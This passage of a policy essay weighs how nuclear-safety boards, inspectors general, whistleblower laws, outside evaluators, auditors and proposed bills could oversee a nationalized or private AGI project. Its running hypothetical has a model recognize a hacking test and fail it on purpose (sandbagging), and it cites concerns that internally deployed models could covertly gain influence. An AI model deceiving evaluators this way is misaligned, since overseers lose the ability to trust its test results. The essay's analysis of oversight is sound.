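Hastings-Woodhouse would model the selection of experts on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that Congress created in 1988 to monitor safety at the government's nuclear weapons plants. The board can investigate and issue formal recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer but can reject, as the department did with a 2019 recommendation on the tritium facilities at Savannah River in South Carolina. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI board's decisions to be binding partly for this reason.

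The board has also had to fight for access. In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that sharply limited the board's contact with the department's contractors, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites*. Congress responded by strengthening the board's legal right to information, and in 2022 the two agencies signed an agreement that seemed to settle the dispute. The law now requires the department to provide "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary.

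The dispute returned while the board was losing members. It should have five, but it had only two from January 2025 (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). One left in October, leaving Patricia Lee as the sole member (Nuclear News, 2025, *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*). That autumn, The Spokesman-Review reported a warning from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, that the board would be able to offer little more than informal advice after a year without a quorum of three.

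In a letter to the energy secretary of 29 April 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported that it still had no quorum and that some department officials cited this as a reason not to answer its requests. The board also wrote that early in the year the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, had withdrawn the board staff's longstanding access to several meetings, databases and regular reports. The administration had also paused cooperation with a review of electrical testers used on nuclear explosives while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction. In a memorandum of 10 March, the department asserted that the secretary could decide such questions independently of the board. The board replied that the law gives the secretary no such power.

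The board has had successes too. Workers at the Pantex plant in Texas raised concerns about how contractors checked the quality of certain components that help keep nuclear explosives safe during assembly and dismantling. The board then opened a formal investigation. In October 2025 it sent the department its results, which identified 19 opportunities for improvement, and released a public version. The department missed the April deadline for its response. The board could examine some of the most sensitive work in the government and tell the public about it, but it could not make the department respond on time or act on the results.

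Vacancies weaken an advisory board without stopping the work, but an AGI project that legally needed a board's approval would have to stop if the board could not vote. The president would then have a strong reason to fill the seats, though perhaps with people who would approve everything. Members of a board with binding power can still be dismissed. In June 2025 President Trump, without publicly giving a cause, removed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose decisions bind the operators of civilian reactors.

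### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general have broad powers to obtain an agency's records, issue subpoenas and receive complaints from employees, but the president can dismiss them fairly easily. On 24 January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including Robert Storch at the Defense Department, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law but declined to reinstate them, reasoning that he could give proper notice and dismiss them again.

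The defence secretary can also stop the department's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, but must tell Congress. The GAO has more protection from the president, who cannot dismiss its head. It has examined urgent national projects, including the 2020 programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, but intelligence agencies have often resisted its reviews. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either the GAO or an ordinary inspector general's office has enough technical expertise to judge an AGI project's safety methods.

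An inspector general who remains in office can uncover abuses that no outsider could. In January 2003 John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, began a review of its secret interrogation programme after a senior official reported unauthorized methods. Helgerson's staff could read internal cables and question the people involved. Their classified report of May 2004 found that interrogators had exceeded what the Justice Department had approved, in one case by threatening a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. The next month the agency's director, George Tenet, suspended the programme's harshest techniques. The CIA later resumed some of them with new legal approval. The public could not read most of the report until August 2009, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it.

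That review depended on an insider's warning, and an AGI project would depend on such warnings too. A 2013 law, which Congress made permanent in 2016, protects many employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an AI researcher might struggle to meet this test, because experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and when one might happen. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. It is also unclear whether existing law protects employees who use an internal dissent channel.

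Whistleblower protections would also depend on which part of the government ran the project. The contractor law does not cover work for intelligence agencies, whose staff have separate and generally weaker protections. Even where the law applies, it protects disclosures only to certain recipients, such as members of Congress, inspectors general, the GAO and the contractor's own managers. It would not protect a researcher who took a concern to METR or a newspaper, even if nothing in the disclosure was classified.

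## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

An outside evaluator's freedom and a whistleblower's protection would both depend on details such as who paid for the research and whether it was classified. The same test result could have very different consequences under different forms of nationalization, though writers on both sides often treat nationalization as a single arrangement.

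### One finding under three kinds of control

In a hypothetical case, an outside evaluator tests an unreleased model's ability to attack computer networks. The model scores badly, but its raw chain of thought shows that it recognized the test and failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is alarming partly because the developer can no longer rely on the model's other reassuring test results.

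If a private company had embedded assessors, they and the company's risk staff would learn of the sandbagging at about the same time. Whether the public learned of it would depend on the contract. Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the evaluator could publish its conclusion, though perhaps with little of the evidence. Under Transluce's terms at OpenAI, the evaluator couldn't publish anything if the model was internal-only, and the finding would go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

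Hardly anyone outside the company could force it to respond. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Sandbagging on a hacking test might qualify. But the law exempts these reports from public-records requests and does not let the state order a company to withdraw a model. The evaluator would have to rely mostly on publicity, which might not work.

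Suppose instead the company had trained the model under a defence contract, with no change of owner and nothing classified. A standard clause in Pentagon contracts forbids contractors to release even unclassified information about the work to outsiders without a contracting officer's written approval. It makes exceptions for information already public and for work the officer has designated as fundamental research. The company might therefore need permission to show the evaluator the model, and again to let the evaluator publish. The Pentagon also uses other kinds of agreement in which such terms are negotiable, so an evaluator could keep its rights if someone insisted on them at the start.

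The Pentagon would have more power over the company than any outsider has now, since it could refuse the model or withhold payment until the company fixed it. But it might want the model badly enough to accept a promise to fix it. Inspectors general and congressional committees could investigate, although under Trump's November order the company would have to notify the White House of any request from Congress. If the company sold a version of the same model to the public, the evaluator might find the sandbagging there and publish without asking permission.

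In a fully classified project, only cleared testers with a need to know would see the result, along with their superiors and any inspector general or member of Congress they told. The evaluator could publish only what the government approved. But the project's director could stop people using the model the same day, and the president could overrule a director who refused. A civilian board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposes could also withhold its approval. The classified project might therefore respond fastest if the people in charge took the finding seriously. If they did not, outsiders could not complain, because they would not know about the finding.

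In this example, the contract terms and the decision to classify matter more than who owns the company. A government laboratory that did not classify the result could publish it the next day. The government has not yet written a charter for a nationalized project, so Aschenbrenner and his critics are partly arguing about different imagined projects. A charter would settle much of their disagreement by specifying who outside the chain of command could see test results, publish them or stop the work.

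### Would private companies stay open?

Nationalization can only end scrutiny that would otherwise have continued. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), gives reasons to doubt that scrutiny would continue even without nationalization. It focuses on internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it.

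AI researchers are among the scarcest and most valuable workers at an AI company. If a model can do their work, the company can use it to build a better model, which can do the work even faster. Stix and colleagues expected this to create a "winner takes all" dynamic and to give companies a competitive reason to sell less of their best technology. Companies might then keep their most advanced systems internal, possibly for as long as those systems were in use.

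Stix and colleagues described two main dangers. A model that was automating research could pursue its own goals and gain resources and influence without anyone detecting it. A company could also accumulate enough power to threaten democratic institutions before the public noticed. In a footnote they added that companies might merge with a government project or undergo soft nationalization, and that many of the same concerns would remain. Their argument therefore implies that outsiders could lose sight of the most important models under either private or government ownership.

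Since then, companies have held back some powerful models but kept releasing others, and Apollo itself now has a team inside OpenAI. The federal government has encouraged this kind of outside scrutiny. On 3 December 2026, the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed that the companies would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The chairs and company leaders also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

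Semafor described the underlying accord as nonbinding, so a company could miss the deadline without breaking the law. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor also has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The most informative test will come when an evaluator's finding could make a company lose a major release or its lead over a rival. If companies still admit evaluators after that, nationalization would put a lot of useful scrutiny at risk. If they stop, a government takeover would end less scrutiny, and inspectors general might see more than METR could have seen at a private company.

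### Can outsiders trust a check they cannot see?

Apollo's remedy did not depend on full publication either. Stix and colleagues recommended that companies share information about internal systems with selected people, including cleared staff and government agencies. They suggested the government could offer access to energy and better security in return. This approach assumes a small audience can check a developer's work on everyone else's behalf.

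Financial auditors already do something similar when they examine a company's private records and publish an opinion that investors can use without seeing those records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed adapting this practice to AI. Auditors would get secure access to models, training processes, records of how a company used its computing power, and staff interviews. They would examine the whole organization, since a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. The public would get a summarized or redacted report, while executives, the board and sometimes regulators would get the full one.

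The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The lowest is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, auditors see more private information and take less on trust, and Brundage and colleagues want leading developers to reach it soon. At the highest level, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible, so even a willing developer cannot currently give the public that kind of assurance, and neither could a classified project.

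Brundage and colleagues include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who might benefit if auditing grew. But their proposal would also restrict auditors, who would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, which could happen within days. A nonprofit body would supervise the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises auditors of companies listed in the United States.

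The government would have the final say on that body's standards. This is reasonable when auditors examine private companies, but under nationalization the government would be approving the standards for audits of its own project. Brundage and colleagues also wanted private auditors so that the public would not have to rely entirely on the government's expertise. A state project could still hire private auditors, but it would need a supervisor independent of the officials running the project, perhaps one answering to Congress.

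#### The cryptography disclosure

In December 2026 two companies and two governments showed how findings can be confirmed without being published. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned, without elaborating, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Two days earlier Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against newer encryption standards, but it was unclear whether the warning referred to that research.

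The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and said it was for the NSA to answer questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

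On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said they had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

The companies had a good reason to withhold the methods, since attackers could have used them before defenders switched to safer encryption. Whitehouse's confirmation gave the public more than the companies' word, but the public could not tell how Britain had checked the finding or how serious it was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

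Cryptographic attacks are also unusually easy to confirm in private, because a qualified mathematician can usually work out whether a proposed attack is valid. Evidence of sandbagging is harder to interpret, because one expert might see deliberate deception where another sees an ordinary mistake. If a government agency said only that it had examined such evidence and was satisfied, outsiders would have much less reason to accept its conclusion, and would need to see at least some of its reasoning.

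#### What government testers publish

Government testers have sometimes been more forthcoming. In late 2024 the American and British AI institutes published detailed joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 the American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that they performed worse than leading American models and were easier for attackers to hijack.

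In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. So a government body can publish an alarming finding about a model that most people cannot use. But the institute has said since 2024 that it withholds proprietary and security-sensitive material.

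These institutes tested other organizations' models. CAISI had little to lose by criticizing DeepSeek, and the British institute was not responsible for Mythos. If CAISI evaluated a model built by the US government, a bad result would reflect on its own administration.

#### Government evaluators in private companies

A bill before Congress would give official testers much more power without changing who owns the companies. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, in the House. They published an outline on 19 November 2026, and on 2 December Targeted News Service carried Beyer's announcement of the draft text.

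*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. This testing would cover the unreleased models that worried Apollo. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISI could require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grew. In the invented example, evaluators who found sandbagging could therefore report it to someone able to stop the company from using the model.

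Maloy said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" (quoted in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The evaluators would come from outside the companies but work for the government, so this would be official oversight. If the government later took over the companies, the evaluators and the developers would have the same employer. Two rival bills, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, rely instead on independent verification organizations, which might leave a larger role for groups such as METR.

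All three bills would let the government block dangerous models while the companies stayed private. This weakens the argument that only a state project could force developers to act safely, though Congress has not passed any of them. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, while emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately. The evaluators could therefore start work after the critical year that Aschenbrenner expects.

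### Does keeping out spies require keeping out the public?

Officials kept the Manhattan Project secret from most of Congress, but Stalin's government learned about it from spies who worked on it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation in 1944, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, independently passed on information about it. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb closely modeled on the American design. Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union, but a common estimate is one or two years.

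Fuchs and Hall had authorized access to the project, so hiding it from voters did nothing to stop their spying. Secrecy also gave the Soviets a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin.

The secrecy may still have helped. Germany and Japan appear to have learned little about the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union might have learned more without the project's security rules. Los Alamos let its scientists discuss their work across divisions more freely than General Groves wanted, which helped them solve problems but probably also helped Fuchs spy. An AGI project would face the same conflict, because a spy among its safety testers would see whatever the other testers saw.

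Forethought's analysis of centralization suggests a similar pattern. Hadshar and Davidson could not tell whether a single project would make theft less likely overall, but they thought it would protect better against weaker groups than against China, which has great resources and would try harder to steal if the United States merged its projects. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because he worries most about theft by China.

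Even if a single project protected the weights better, that alone would not require the government to hide its test results. Publishing a finding that a model sandbags does not give a rival the weights or the training methods. But some test results do need protection. A full account of how a model broke into a power company's network could help an attacker repeat it, and detailed measurements of AI's contribution to research might show a rival what to try next. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in November.

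Giving evaluators access creates a separate risk, because a spy could bribe or hack them even if they never publish anything. Brundage and colleagues would limit this risk by showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under strict nondisclosure agreements. They also suggest having AI summarize information that is too sensitive to share directly. Kokotajlo's monitored interface would serve the same purpose. These measures would not remove the risk, but a few dozen evaluators would add little to it in a project that already employed thousands of people.

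Officials could settle much of this case by case, by asking whether a disclosure would help someone steal, copy or misuse a model. In the invented example, they could announce that the model had deliberately failed a hacking test and explain what they had done about it, but keep secret the weights, the attack techniques and any details that would help another model avoid detection.
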